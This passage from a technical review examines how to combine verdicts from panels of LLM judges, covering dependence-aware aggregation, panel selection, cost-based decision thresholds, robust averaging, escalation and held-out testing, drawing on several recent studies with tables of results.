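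The imaginary panel with misleading items has the same property. Its majority vote levels off at about 90%, but with unlimited judges, exactly 75% of them would pass a misleading bad output and 83.3% would pass an ordinary good one. A rule based on these figures could tell the two apart, but it would fail with only nine judges or if the pass rates drifted by a few points. The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't show that real AI judges behave this way.

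### Results of the Ising models

The paper tests six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models, on three tasks: deciding whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a news summary is accurate. The presentation of the same work at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports different figures, so each cell gives the paper's accuracy first and the presentation's second.

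| Task | Equal vote | Weights assuming independence | Shared couplings | Label-dependent couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% / – | 82% / 82.0% | 88% / 89.9% | 90% / 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69% / – | 72% / 69.4% | 77% / 78.0% | 79% / 79.2% |
| Summaries | 60% / – | 61% / 73.7% | 64% / 80.6% | 68% / 80.1% |

The presentation lists ten judges, but its counts for each company add up to eleven. The extra judges may explain why accuracy on summaries rose by 12 to 17 points. They also moved the simpler of the two Ising models slightly ahead on that task. In both versions, modelling the dependence between judges is several points more accurate on every task than using weights that assume independence.

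The main comparison leaves out the best single judge, which is a serious omission for the summaries. About half of the summaries contain factual errors, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The equal vote of six capable models was right only 60% of the time, and one of the six might well have beaten every combination in the paper.

### Separating quality from length

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, look for the hidden influences behind the judges' scores. They assume that each score depends on the output's quality and on confounders, such as length, that affect several judges at once. Their method for numerical scores has four steps:

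1. Calculate the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. An entry is zero if two judges' scores are unrelated once the other judges' scores are known.
2. Split this matrix into two parts. One contains a few direct links between particular pairs of judges, and the other contains a small number of hidden factors that affect many judges.
3. Treat the strongest hidden factor as quality and the others as confounders.
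4. Weight each judge by how strongly its scores respond to the quality factor.

The third step fails if length causes more of the shared variation than quality does, because the panel would then reward length. When Zhao and colleagues simulated a dominant confounder, this version's accuracy fell towards chance.

The guarantee for this version also requires the judges' responses to quality to be orthogonal to their responses to each confounder. This means that when each judge's response to quality is multiplied by its response to the confounder, the products must sum to zero. For judges A and B above, with length as the confounder, the sum is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. A length bias that pushes all the good judges in the same direction violates the assumption, though Zhao and colleagues show that small violations cause only small errors.

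A second version, CARE-Tensor, avoids this requirement. It sorts the judges into three groups that seem independent given the hidden factors. It then uses how scores vary jointly across the three groups to estimate how each judge scores good and bad outputs, with and without a confounder. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an output is good. This version stayed accurate in the simulation with a dominant confounder, but Zhao and colleagues had given it the correct grouping of judges.

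In a more realistic check, they added two people and two simple programs, one sensitive to length and the other to certain words, to a panel of ten small models. The length program and Gemma 3 1B loaded strongly on the length factor (0.74 and 0.60), while the people hardly loaded on it at all. The quality factor is less reassuring, because Mistral 7B had a loading of 0.80 and each person only 0.34, although human ratings are the target. A single person's ratings are noisy, which lowers the loading, but the factor may also reflect preferences that the models share but people don't.

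On six scoring tasks, the first version had lower average error than every other rule tested. The headline 26.8% reduction in error is from UltraFeedback and is relative to majority voting, a poor way to combine numerical scores. Relative to a simple average, the reduction was 9% on UltraFeedback and ranged from 5% to 33% across the six tasks. An earlier workshop version, *From Many Voices to One*, reported a maximum reduction of 25.15%.

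On tasks with a two-way answer, the results depend on the version:

| Task | Equal vote | Best older rule | CARE, first version | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better response | 70.1% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer response | 69.8% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 62.6% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
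| Summary comparisons | 60.0% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat the best older rule on five of the six tasks, while the first version of CARE lost to an equal vote on three. Choosing between the two versions therefore requires labels, as does tuning either one. Zhao and colleagues reserved 15% of the data for tuning, which is 750 labelled items on a task with 5,000. A builder with that many labels could also fit a regression or identify the best judge, but the paper doesn't compare CARE with either approach.

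The judges were also small, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. CARE's best result on Chatbot Arena was 58.0%, well below the 64.7% that Sun and colleagues reported for a single judge with 7 or 8 billion parameters, although the samples differ.

### Whether better rules help

These gains seem to contradict the nine-judge study, in which Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy weights closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. The studies disagree partly because they used different judges, rules and baselines.

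| Study | Judges | Change in accuracy from an equal vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 large models | −2.5 to +1.4 points | Beat the equal vote on 3 of 4 tasks |
| *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, label-dependent version | 6 large models | +8 to +10 points | Not compared |
| Zhao and colleagues, CARE-Tensor | 11 to 20 small models | +3 to +21 points | Not compared |

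The nine-judge study did not test an Ising model or CARE. Its argument that confounder-aware methods face the same limit, because the judges supply only about two independent votes, is too strong. Without noise, the errors of judges A and B are perfectly correlated, so the effective-votes formula would count the pair as one vote, yet subtracting their scores recovers quality exactly. The formula limits what averaging can achieve, and a signed or quadratic rule can do better. Such a rule has less information to use when the judges give pass-or-fail verdicts instead of scores.

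The tasks also left different amounts of room for improvement. Reweighting could change little on MNLI, where the nine judges were about equally accurate. In the other two studies, the equal vote often performed poorly, and older rules that don't model shared bias already improved on it. On the summary comparisons, for example, averaging the scores gained 8.3 points over the equal vote, compared with 21.4 for CARE-Tensor.

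The most useful comparison would be with the best single judge. In the nine-judge study, that judge beat the equal vote by 6.5 points on SNLI, a gain similar to several that Zhao and colleagues report for CARE-Tensor. A complicated rule that gains six points over an equal vote may therefore do no more than identify the best judge. The evidence supports modelling shared errors when the judges are mediocre and the builder has thousands of items, but it doesn't yet show that such a rule beats a strong judge alone.

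### What 32 judges are worth

The other remedy is to change the panel. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* provides the largest test of this. The models it tests come from ten companies and include GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The 32 judges labelled 1,000 items from each of the three language-inference datasets used in the nine-judge study. A partly different panel of 32 labelled 1,000 online comments as toxic or not, for comparison with 176,251 human votes.

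The study shows that the worth of a panel depends on what the builder wants from it. Its first measure is the usual number of effective votes, based on errors against the majority label. The second asks how closely the panel's spread of labels matches people's. If $p_{il}$ is the share of people who gave item $i$ the label $l$, then the labels of $m$ randomly chosen people miss those shares by an expected squared error of $H/m$, where

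$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(1 - \sum_l p_{il}^2\Bigr)$$

A panel whose squared error is $E$ is therefore equivalent to $H/E$ people. On MNLI, $H$ is about 0.454 and $E$ is 0.197, which gives 2.3 people. The third measure, diversity, is the number of people whose departures from the human average would vary in as many different ways as the judges' do.

| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxic comments |
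|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| People, by match to the human spread | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| People, by diversity | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. On the second measure, an unlimited panel would be worth 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66 people on the three inference tasks, and the 32 judges already reach 94% to 96% of those limits.

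Diversity gives the highest figures, but it is a poor target by itself because it ignores the size of the judges' errors. A judge that makes frequent, unusual errors can make a panel more diverse while moving the panel's labels further from people's. Among panels of the same size, the more diverse ones were nearly always closer to the human spread on MNLI, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96, but on AlphaNLI the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.42.

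Changing the order of the answer options didn't produce independent opinions either. It changed some of the judges' labels, but in 86 of 91 comparisons the new labels were still more closely tied to the other judges' errors than labels changed at random by the same amount would have been.

### Replacing strong but redundant judges

The same study tested whether a builder should just pick the most accurate judges. It compared the top five judges and the top seven with every other possible panel of the same size, about 200,000 panels of five and 3.4 million panels of seven. On all four datasets and at both sizes, at least one other panel was both more accurate and more diverse than the panel of top judges.

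The builder doesn't have to search every possible panel. Replacing one or two of the top judges leaves 3,645 panels of five to check, or 6,475 panels of seven. From these, the study chose either the most diverse panel that was still more accurate than the top judges, or the most accurate panel.

| Dataset and panel size | Top judges | Most diverse replacement | Most accurate replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
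| MNLI, 5 | 73.25% | +0.80 points | +1.00 |
| MNLI, 7 | 72.15% | +0.20 | +2.35 |
| SNLI, 5 | 86.85% | +0.25 | +1.50 |
| SNLI, 7 | 85.90% | +1.10 | +2.70 |
| AlphaNLI, 5 | 93.80% | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| AlphaNLI, 7 | 93.90% | +0.10 | +0.70 |
| Toxic comments, 5 | 68.50% | +0.30 | +1.40 |
| Toxic comments, 7 | 68.60% | +0.10 | +0.80 |

The most diverse replacements raised accuracy by 0.10 to 1.10 points and the diversity measure by 25% to 56%. They also brought the panel's labels closer to the human spread, by 11% to 33% on the second measure. The replaced judges ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy. The new ones ranked between 15th and last, but they didn't repeat the errors of the judges that stayed.

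However, the study chose these panels on the same 1,000 items it used to test them. A gain of 0.10 points is one item, and the best of several thousand panels will look better than it is. The number of alternative panels that beat the top judges is more informative. On SNLI, two-thirds of the 6,475 alternatives beat the top seven, which suggests that those seven were a poor combination. On MNLI, only 85 of the 3,645 alternatives beat the top five, and luck could account for many of them. The study also compared the panels with the top five or seven judges, not with the best judge alone.

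### Choosing judges by what they add

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that picking the most accurate judges is best if errors are independent and the builder combines the verdicts optimally. For judges that share errors, they propose building the panel one member at a time, each time adding the judge whose verdict gives the most information about the correct label beyond what the existing verdicts give.

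If errors are equally likely on true and false statements, this added information is

$$I(Y; X_j) - I(X_j; X_S) + I(E_j; E_S)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. $Y$ is the correct label, $X_j$ and $E_j$ are the new judge's verdict and error, and $X_S$ and $E_S$ are the verdicts and errors of the current panel. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises verdicts that the panel could have predicted. The third term rewards errors related to the panel's because, as with judges A and B, one judge's verdict can help correct another's if their errors are related in a known way.

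In the tests, models judged whether a proposed answer to an exam question was correct, which is close to ordinary grading. With 12 models on medical questions from MedMCQA, the method's best panel had five members and was wrong on 16.3% of items, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. In one typical run, GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9%. On MMLU, the best panel had six members and an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models and about 15.0% for GPT-4.1 alone. On both datasets, a panel of the most accurate models did about as well as its best member, and choosing by information lowered the error rate by less than a percentage point.

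Even that gain took thousands of labels, because Turkmen and colleagues used 80% of each dataset to choose the members and to learn the correct label for every possible set of verdicts. Thirteen judges can give 8,192 different sets of verdicts, about as many as there were labelled items. The full panel of 13 was wrong on 17.1% of the MMLU items, more often than GPT-4.1 alone.

Turkmen and colleagues also prove that, under their model, the error rate can't reach zero however many judges the builder adds. If every judge is right with probability $\alpha$, and a correlation $\rho$ links the judges' underlying tendencies to err, the error rate approaches

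$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 80% accuracy and the average correlation of 0.55 measured on MedMCQA, this limit is about 13%. The Ising theorem has the opposite result, with an error rate that falls to zero, because there the pattern of agreement differs between good and bad outputs. Turkmen and colleagues assume that it doesn't, so no rule can tell a shared mistake from a shared success.

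### Mixing model families

Much of the benefit in Turkmen and colleagues' tests came from mixing companies. The top models by accuracy on MedMCQA included four from OpenAI. The information method kept two of them and added Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Correlations between models on that dataset were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. But variety alone was not enough. A rule that rewarded accuracy and penalised predictable verdicts, but ignored the third term, soon added GPT-4.1-nano, one of the weakest models. The rule's error rate levelled off around 17.3%.

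The Ising couplings show a less consistent pattern. The ICML presentation reports that judges from the same company always have stronger couplings, and this holds for relevance and toxicity. On toxicity, the average coupling was 0.44 to 0.57 within a company and 0.30 between companies. But on summaries, the two DeepSeek models had a coupling of 0.10, slightly below the between-company average of 0.11. The 32-judge study also found that the benefit of mixing families depended on the task, and in the nine-judge study the most correlated pairs came from different companies.

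One likely reason for the mixed results is that a company's name is only a rough guide to how similar two models are. GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions are close relatives, as are the two Phi-4 reasoning models that outvoted better judges in Laddha and colleagues' panels. Two models that a company released years apart may have less in common. When the builder has no labels, avoiding close relatives is therefore a sensible way to shortlist judges. Once the builder has a few hundred labels, the judges' actual errors are a better guide. The most useful addition is a reasonably accurate judge that is right where the current panel is wrong.

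## Choosing a decision rule by the cost of each mistake

A panel's weights set how much each verdict counts, but the builder still has to decide how strong the combined evidence must be before an output passes. That cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Passing a faulty medical answer may do far more harm than rejecting a good one. A team that reads every rejected output by hand may care more about rejecting good outputs by mistake.

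### The cut-off on the panel's probability

Let $p$ be the panel's probability that an output is good, $C_b$ the cost of passing a bad output and $C_g$ the cost of failing a good one. On average, passing the output costs $(1-p)C_b$ and failing it costs $pC_g$. Passing is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_g}$$

With equal costs, the cut-off is 50%. If passing a bad output costs nine times as much as failing a good one, it is 90%. In log-odds, the rule is to pass the output when

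$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_i e_i > \ln\frac{C_b}{C_g}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of good outputs and $e_i$ is the evidence from judge $i$'s verdict. The costs appear only on the right, so a builder whose costs change can move the cut-off and leave the weights alone.

The share of good outputs, or base rate, matters as much as the losses from each kind of mistake. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on both good and bad outputs, and it fails an output. The probability that the output is good is 10% if half of all outputs are good, 50% if 90% are good, and about 92% if 99% are good. A builder who loses ten times as much from passing a bad output as from failing a good one should pass an output only if it is at least 91% likely to be good. Even this builder should override the judge and pass the output when 99% of all outputs are good.

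The formula works only if the probability is accurate, and weights that assume the judges' errors are independent usually overstate the panel's certainty. A safer method is to reweight a sample of labelled outputs to match the mix in ordinary use, try several cut-offs on it, and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

### Majority, unanimity and veto

Familiar voting rules are also cut-offs. Suppose a strong judge passes 90% of good outputs and fails 90% of bad ones, while two lenient judges also pass 90% of good outputs but fail only 60% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, a rule that requires all three to pass an output will pass 72.9% of good outputs (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 1.6% of bad ones (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4). The same arithmetic gives the error rates for the other rules. The last two columns show when each rule has the lowest expected cost, with the cost of passing a bad output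 given as a multiple of the cost of failing a good one.

| Pass the output if | Good outputs failed | Bad outputs passed | Cheapest at these costs, 90% good | Cheapest at these costs, 50% good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any judge passes it | 0.1% | 67.6% | 0.03 to 0.38 | 0.003 to 0.04 |
| The strong judge or both lenient ones pass it | 1.9% | 24.4% | 0.38 to 2.25 | 0.04 to 0.25 |
| A majority passes it | 2.8% | 20.8% | 2.25 to 5.1 | 0.25 to 0.56 |
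| A majority passes it and the strong judge does not veto it | 10.9% | 6.4% | 5.1 to 30 | 0.56 to 3.4 |
| All three pass it, so any judge can veto it | 27.1% | 1.6% | 30 to 410 | 3.4 to 46 |

When 90% of outputs are good, a majority vote does the least harm on average only if wrongly passing an output is about two to five times as harmful as wrongly failing one. If the two mistakes are equally harmful and half the outputs are good, the strong judge should have a veto. Following the strong judge alone is never the best rule here, because the other two judges add independent evidence.

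A rule that errs only when several judges are wrong together gives less protection when the judges share errors. Suppose the two lenient judges pass the same 40% of bad outputs, including every one that the strong judge passes, and all three judges fail the same 10% of good outputs. The unanimous rule then passes 10% of bad outputs, the same as the strong judge alone, instead of the 1.6% it would pass if errors were independent. It also fails only 10% of good outputs instead of 27.1%, because the judges' false alarms coincide. The majority rule passes 40% of bad outputs, nearly twice the rate with independent errors. If one pass is enough, the panel fails 10% of good outputs instead of 0.1%.

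*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 27 cases in which a panel of three judges sided for or against a claim when it should have reported conflicting evidence. A veto could have corrected only the 13 cases in which one judge reported the conflict and the other two outvoted it. In the other 14, the panel was unanimous.

### Strict and lenient members

A veto, which lets any one judge fail an output, gives the strictest judge the most influence, while a rule that needs every judge to fail an output gives the most lenient judge the most influence. Judges can differ greatly in strictness. When *UDHRBench* (2026) tested judges on human-rights violations, the model Fanar missed about 14 violations for each acceptable response it wrongly flagged, while ChatGPT wrongly flagged more acceptable responses than it missed violations. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered Fanar's ratio to about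 five to one, so a builder who changes a prompt should set the cut-off again.

Even a majority vote tends to reflect its members' biases. The seven-judge panel in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) had more strict judges than lenient ones, and its errors on close votes were skewed towards rejecting good answers.

Most panels probably have the opposite problem. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge other models' feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback, and a majority vote caught 19.2%. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges voted "invalid" caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

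That rule is better for estimating a model's overall quality than for sorting individual items. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so in 1,000 items the rule wrongly fails about 42 and wrongly passes about 52. These errors nearly cancel in the total, and the estimated share of valid feedback was at most 2.8 points off for any of six models, compared with 4.8 for majority vote. But the rule still misjudges more than 90 items, while passing everything would misjudge only 75. Jain and colleagues also needed labelled data to find that four was the best number.

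Missing verdicts can shift a cut-off unintentionally. In the same study, 9.7% of verdicts were missing or unreadable. The majority rule required eight "valid" votes out of 14, so a missing vote had the same effect as an "invalid" one. The rule's largest error was 14.8 points until the researchers recovered most of the lost verdicts. The four-vote veto's results hardly changed because it counted only explicit "invalid" votes.

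### Unanimous panels for database queries

In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested the strictest rule, under which a panel accepts an answer only if every judge calls it correct. They applied it to database queries, where wrongly accepting a query can corrupt a company's figures without anyone noticing. They asked 15 open models to write queries for 82 requests about an online shop. A query counted as correct only if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten different test databases. The six best models then judged one another's queries and their own, 492 in all, and the rule was evaluated for every possible panel of one to six judges.

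The best single judges had a Youden's J just below 0.4. Some judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best panels of two or three were slightly better, accepting less than about 60% of the wrong queries and still close to 100% of the correct ones. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones.

Most of the change therefore came from a stricter cut-off, and the panels became only slightly better at telling good queries from bad. That improvement may be partly luck, because the best of 15 pairs or 20 trios was picked using the same queries it was scored on. Five of the six models answered almost all the requests correctly, so there were probably few wrong queries.

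The choice of models mattered at every panel size. Panels with both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models often ranked near the top, and panels with the weaker query writers tended to rank near the bottom. CodeLlama had a J of about zero when judging its own queries, while the larger gpt-oss model scored above 0.8 on the same queries. Ullah and Serwadda recommend small unanimous panels over a single judge, but they did not test a majority vote or a rule that gives only the strongest judge a veto.

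### Unanimous fails when faults are rare

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had the opposite problem. Its analysts spent their time on false alarms from judges that checked chatbot replies and lesson materials for faults. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company revised 21 judges, each of which checks for one kind of fault.

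Under the new rule, an output enters the main queue only if every run of a judge fails it. The panel is up to five runs of the same model with the same instructions, and it stops at the first pass. Since most outputs pass, the average stays close to one call per output. The team also chose a model for each kind of fault and rewrote the instructions to ignore doubtful or isolated problems.

On 2,482 artificial test cases, the old judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct. The new ones raised 88, of which 43 were correct. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The new judges also caught all 570 severe faults in a separate set that the team wrote or generated to test them.

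The unanimous rule accounts for only part of this. When the team went from one run to three without changing the instructions, three of the judges raised about 40% fewer flags on average. Those judges had originally flagged less than 2% of cases, so three independent runs would almost never have raised the same false alarm. A drop of only 40% suggests that the runs mostly repeated the same mistakes. Unanimity also can't explain the changes in the five of the 21 final judges that use a single run, including one whose flags fell from 11.3% of cases to none. Nor can it explain the rise in correct flags from 24 to 43, because it can only remove flags. Rohlfs and colleagues' records point to the new instructions as the main cause.

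Rohlfs and colleagues chose the settings on the same cases they used to report the results, and they checked the old flags partly by fixed rules but all the new ones by hand. The severe faults were also deliberately obvious, so catching all of them is weak evidence that the rule would catch moderate ones. They accept that risk for a queue that guides product changes, but warn against using the rule to decide in real time what students see.

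### Averaging numerical scores

When judges give scores, the builder should first put them in common units. Suppose one judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and another's 2 points. In a plain average, the second judge has four times as much influence on the ranking, whether or not it is more accurate. The usual remedy is to convert each score to

$$z_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - \bar s_j}{\text{sd}_j}$$

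where $s_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s score for output $i$, and $\bar s_j$ and $\text{sd}_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that judge's scores. The judges must have scored the same outputs, or a judge that happened to receive better ones will look lenient. The conversion also discards the absolute level. A score of 0 then means average for the batch, so the builder needs labelled outputs to set a pass mark.

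The next choice is how to average the scores. Suppose four judges give an answer 7, 7, 8 and 8 out of 10, and a software fault records the fifth judge's score as 0. The mean falls from 7.5 to 6, while the median is 7. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest scores is about 7.3.

*RoPoLL*, whose subject is this kind of failure, gives a formula for the damage to a mean. If judge $i$ breaks down with probability $\alpha_i$ and its broken scores average $\mu_i$, while working judges are right on average, the mean of $N$ judges has a bias of

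$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i(\mu_i - y)$$

where $y$ is the true score. One broken judge can make this as large as it likes if its scores can lie anywhere, and adding judges provides no fixed limit. A median stays bounded as long as fewer than half of the judges are broken. With three judges, it can tolerate one failure but not two.

The bias is unlimited only if judges can give scores outside the scale. If the software rejects any score outside 0 to 10, one judge in five can move the mean by at most two points. A range check is therefore the easiest defence, though it doesn't catch a wrong score within the range.

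For outputs with several scores, such as accuracy and clarity, *RoPoLL* uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' sets of scores. Taking a separate median for each quality can miss a judge whose individual scores look possible but whose combination is far from everyone else's. The experiments used 13 open models, mostly in panels of three, and replaced some of their scores with artificial errors:

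| Scores | Mean compared with geometric median |
|---|---|
| No artificial errors | Geometric median's error up to 6.4% higher, typically 0.9% |
| Small unbiased errors | Mean slightly better |
| Zeros, or scores reversed on the scale | Little difference |
| 30% of scores replaced by random extremes (one small panel) | Geometric median's error about 19% lower |
| 40% replaced by wild values outside the scale (one panel) | Error of about 9 instead of about 4,951 |

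The advantage is largest against errors that a range check would remove. Real failures were usually replies that the software couldn't read and recorded as zero. They averaged 0.6% of scores on one dataset and 3.4% on another, though the smallest model failed on a third of one dataset. A builder can detect these failures and leave the scores out, which is better than including the zeros in any kind of average.

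Robust averages also discount an outlier when it is right. If a strong judge gives an answer 3 and two weak ones give it 8, the median is 8, so a panel of unequal judges may need a weighted median instead. Robust averages also cannot correct a bias that most judges share. If three of five judges add two points for length, the median will usually include much of that bonus.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that AI judges shared a bias toward low essay grades. Human graders gave 36.3% of their grades in the top two levels, while none of five AI judges gave more than 4.2% there. Across all the study's datasets, the median of several judges was never significantly more accurate than the best of them. A small labelled sample can correct judges that are uniformly too harsh.

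### Paying for another opinion

A builder can also postpone the decision. Suppose a reviewer who is always right costs $R$ per output. Passing an output without review is cheaper than reviewing it when $(1-p)C_b < R$, and failing it is cheaper when $pC_g < R$. The builder should therefore send it to the reviewer when

$$\frac{R}{C_g} < p < 1 - \frac{R}{C_b}$$

If failing a good output costs 1, passing a bad one costs 10 and a review costs 0.2, the reviewer should see every output whose probability of being good is between 20% and 98%. For the panel of one strong and two lenient judges, with 90% of outputs good, those are the outputs with split votes. The reviewer sees about 309 outputs in 1,000, and the total cost is about 79, compared with 162 for the best rule without a reviewer. This saving depends on unanimous verdicts being nearly always right. If the judges share errors as completely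 as in the earlier example, ten bad outputs in 1,000 pass unanimously, and so without review, instead of 1.6.

*CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, 2025) uses a cheaper form of escalation, in which a third AI judge votes only when the first two disagree. On a two-way question, this gives the same verdicts as a majority vote of all three, because the third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. It also has the same weakness as a majority vote, because two weak judges who make the same mistake settle the verdict, and a strong third judge never gets to vote.

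The number of calls saved depends on how often the first two judges disagree. In an earlier version of the work, *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B disagreed on up to 20.3% of TriviaQA answers and 44.3% of answers to questions about recent events. At those rates, each answer takes about 2.2 to 2.4 calls on average instead of three.

The results were good for judges of that generation. In all 16 combinations of four answering models and four datasets, the method's verdicts had a higher kappa with the human majority than any of five single judges, by 0.014 to 0.137. The judges saw reference answers, though, which makes the task easier. The third judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, was no stronger than the rest, since Llama agreed with people more closely in 13 of the 16 combinations. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a cheaper majority vote among judges of roughly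 similar ability than for calling in a stronger judge.

### When agreement should trigger a check

Escalating split votes assumes that unanimous verdicts are safe to accept, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that about 9% of them were wrong. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested the assumption with three small models that had to accept or reject factual claims without looking anything up. The false claims were made by changing a number or a name in true ones.

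Among false claims that GPT-4o could detect, all three judges accepted 15.9% of those with a changed number, 3.13 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. For changed names, the rate was only 3.1%, but 18.13 times the expected rate. Zhou and Lin then compared several rules on new claims, half of them false. In this test, a check means that the same judges vote again, given a trusted reference text.

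| Rule | Numbers: false accepted | Numbers: true accepted | Names: false accepted | Names: true accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| Unanimity | 20.1% | 27.3% | 3.5% | 39.4% |
| Check split votes | 20.1% | 76.2% | 3.5% | 84.1% |
| Check every claim the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Requiring unanimity halved the false acceptances for numbers, but it cut true acceptances just as sharply, and J fell from 0.15 to 0.07. Checking split votes recovered many true claims but corrected none of the unanimous mistakes. Checking the accepted claims removed all the false ones with a similar number of checks, but it couldn't recover true claims that the majority had rejected.

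The choice between these rules again depends on costs. By Zhou and Lin's counts, checking accepted claims is worthwhile if finding a reference costs less than 0.16 to 0.42 times as much as accepting a false claim. Checking every claim is better still if a reference costs less than 0.29 to 0.42 times the value of accepting a true one. (The paper states this last comparison the other way round, but its figures imply this direction.)

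Zhou and Lin propose first measuring shared errors on a labelled sample, then checking accepted claims only if the judges make the same mistakes much more often than chance would predict. When the test found this, their method checked every accepted claim, so the gain came from the checking. The test reliably found the check unnecessary only on a set of claims built to be easy, so it isn't yet clear when a builder can safely skip it on ordinary claims.

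The perfect scores also depend on good references. When a simple search program supplied the references for scientific claims, checking against them cut acceptance of false claims from 21.1% to about 2%, but also cut acceptance of true claims from 59.5% to around 30%. Without references, a panel of larger judges (two models of about 70 billion parameters and one of 27 billion) unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the small models.

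### Fallback judges that repeat confident errors

A cascade uses one judge's confidence instead of disagreement. A cheap judge decides when it is confident and passes the remaining items to a more expensive fallback judge. The cascade's accuracy differs from the fallback's only on the items that the cheap judge keeps:

$$P(\text{kept, cheap right, fallback wrong}) - P(\text{kept, cheap wrong, fallback right})$$

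Rao and Callison-Burch tested cascades that begin with one of two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Across the study's nine datasets, ordinary language-model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much but were significantly more accurate in only a minority of comparisons. On most of the datasets, both decision models were also right more often when they were more confident, as a cascade requires.

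However, the fallback judges tended to be wrong on the same items as the cheap judge. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales and checked how three language models judged them. The models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Escalating those items would have corrected few of them, and a cascade wouldn't escalate them anyway because the cheap judge is confident.

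With the same class of fallback judges, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the test items themselves. Cascades with more expensive fallbacks from the same companies beat the best judge of either price class by at most 1.7 points. In the main test, however, a cascade that matched the best language-model judge cost less than half as much as that judge on seven of the nine datasets with Jev and on six with the Decider.

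Some of Jev's errors may be matters of taste. On datasets with several human raters, 62 of its 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed, and a more capable fallback judge can't settle those disagreements. For items with a correct answer, the fallback should have information the cheap judge lacks, such as a trusted reference or the result of running the code.

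## Checking a panel before relying on it

A panel usually scores higher on the labels its builder used to design it than it will on new items. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. On 100 labelled items, the best scorer of the five will average between 84% and 85%, but that judge will average only 80% on new items. A builder who also uses those 100 items to choose the weights, the prompt and the cut-off has many more chances to pick something that scored well by luck. The final test therefore needs items that the builder did not use to design the panel.

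### The held-out comparison

1. Draw a random sample of the outputs the panel will grade, and have people label them.
2. Split the sample at random into a building part and a test part. Keep items that share a source, such as one document or one student, in the same part.
3. Use the building part to choose the members, prompts, weights and cut-off. Choose the best single judge on the same part, with its own prompt and cut-off.
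4. Fix these choices, then run everything once on the test part.

The panel has to beat the best single judge to justify its extra calls, and it has to beat an equal vote of the same members to justify its weights. It should also beat a constant verdict, such as calling everything valid, which requires no judge calls. Jain and colleagues' majority vote failed this last test until they recovered missing verdicts. Its estimates of the share of valid feedback were off by up to 14.8 percentage points, while calling everything valid would have been off by at most 13.5, because even the worst of the six models they checked wrote valid feedback 86.5% of the time.

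With few labels, the builder can instead use cross-validation, which means building the panel on four-fifths of the items, testing it on the rest, and repeating until every item has been used for testing. The builder must redo every choice each time, including the choice of best judge.

### Testing whether the panel is better

The panel and the best judge grade the same items, so the comparison should be paired. Take a test part of 500 items:

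| | Best judge right | Best judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
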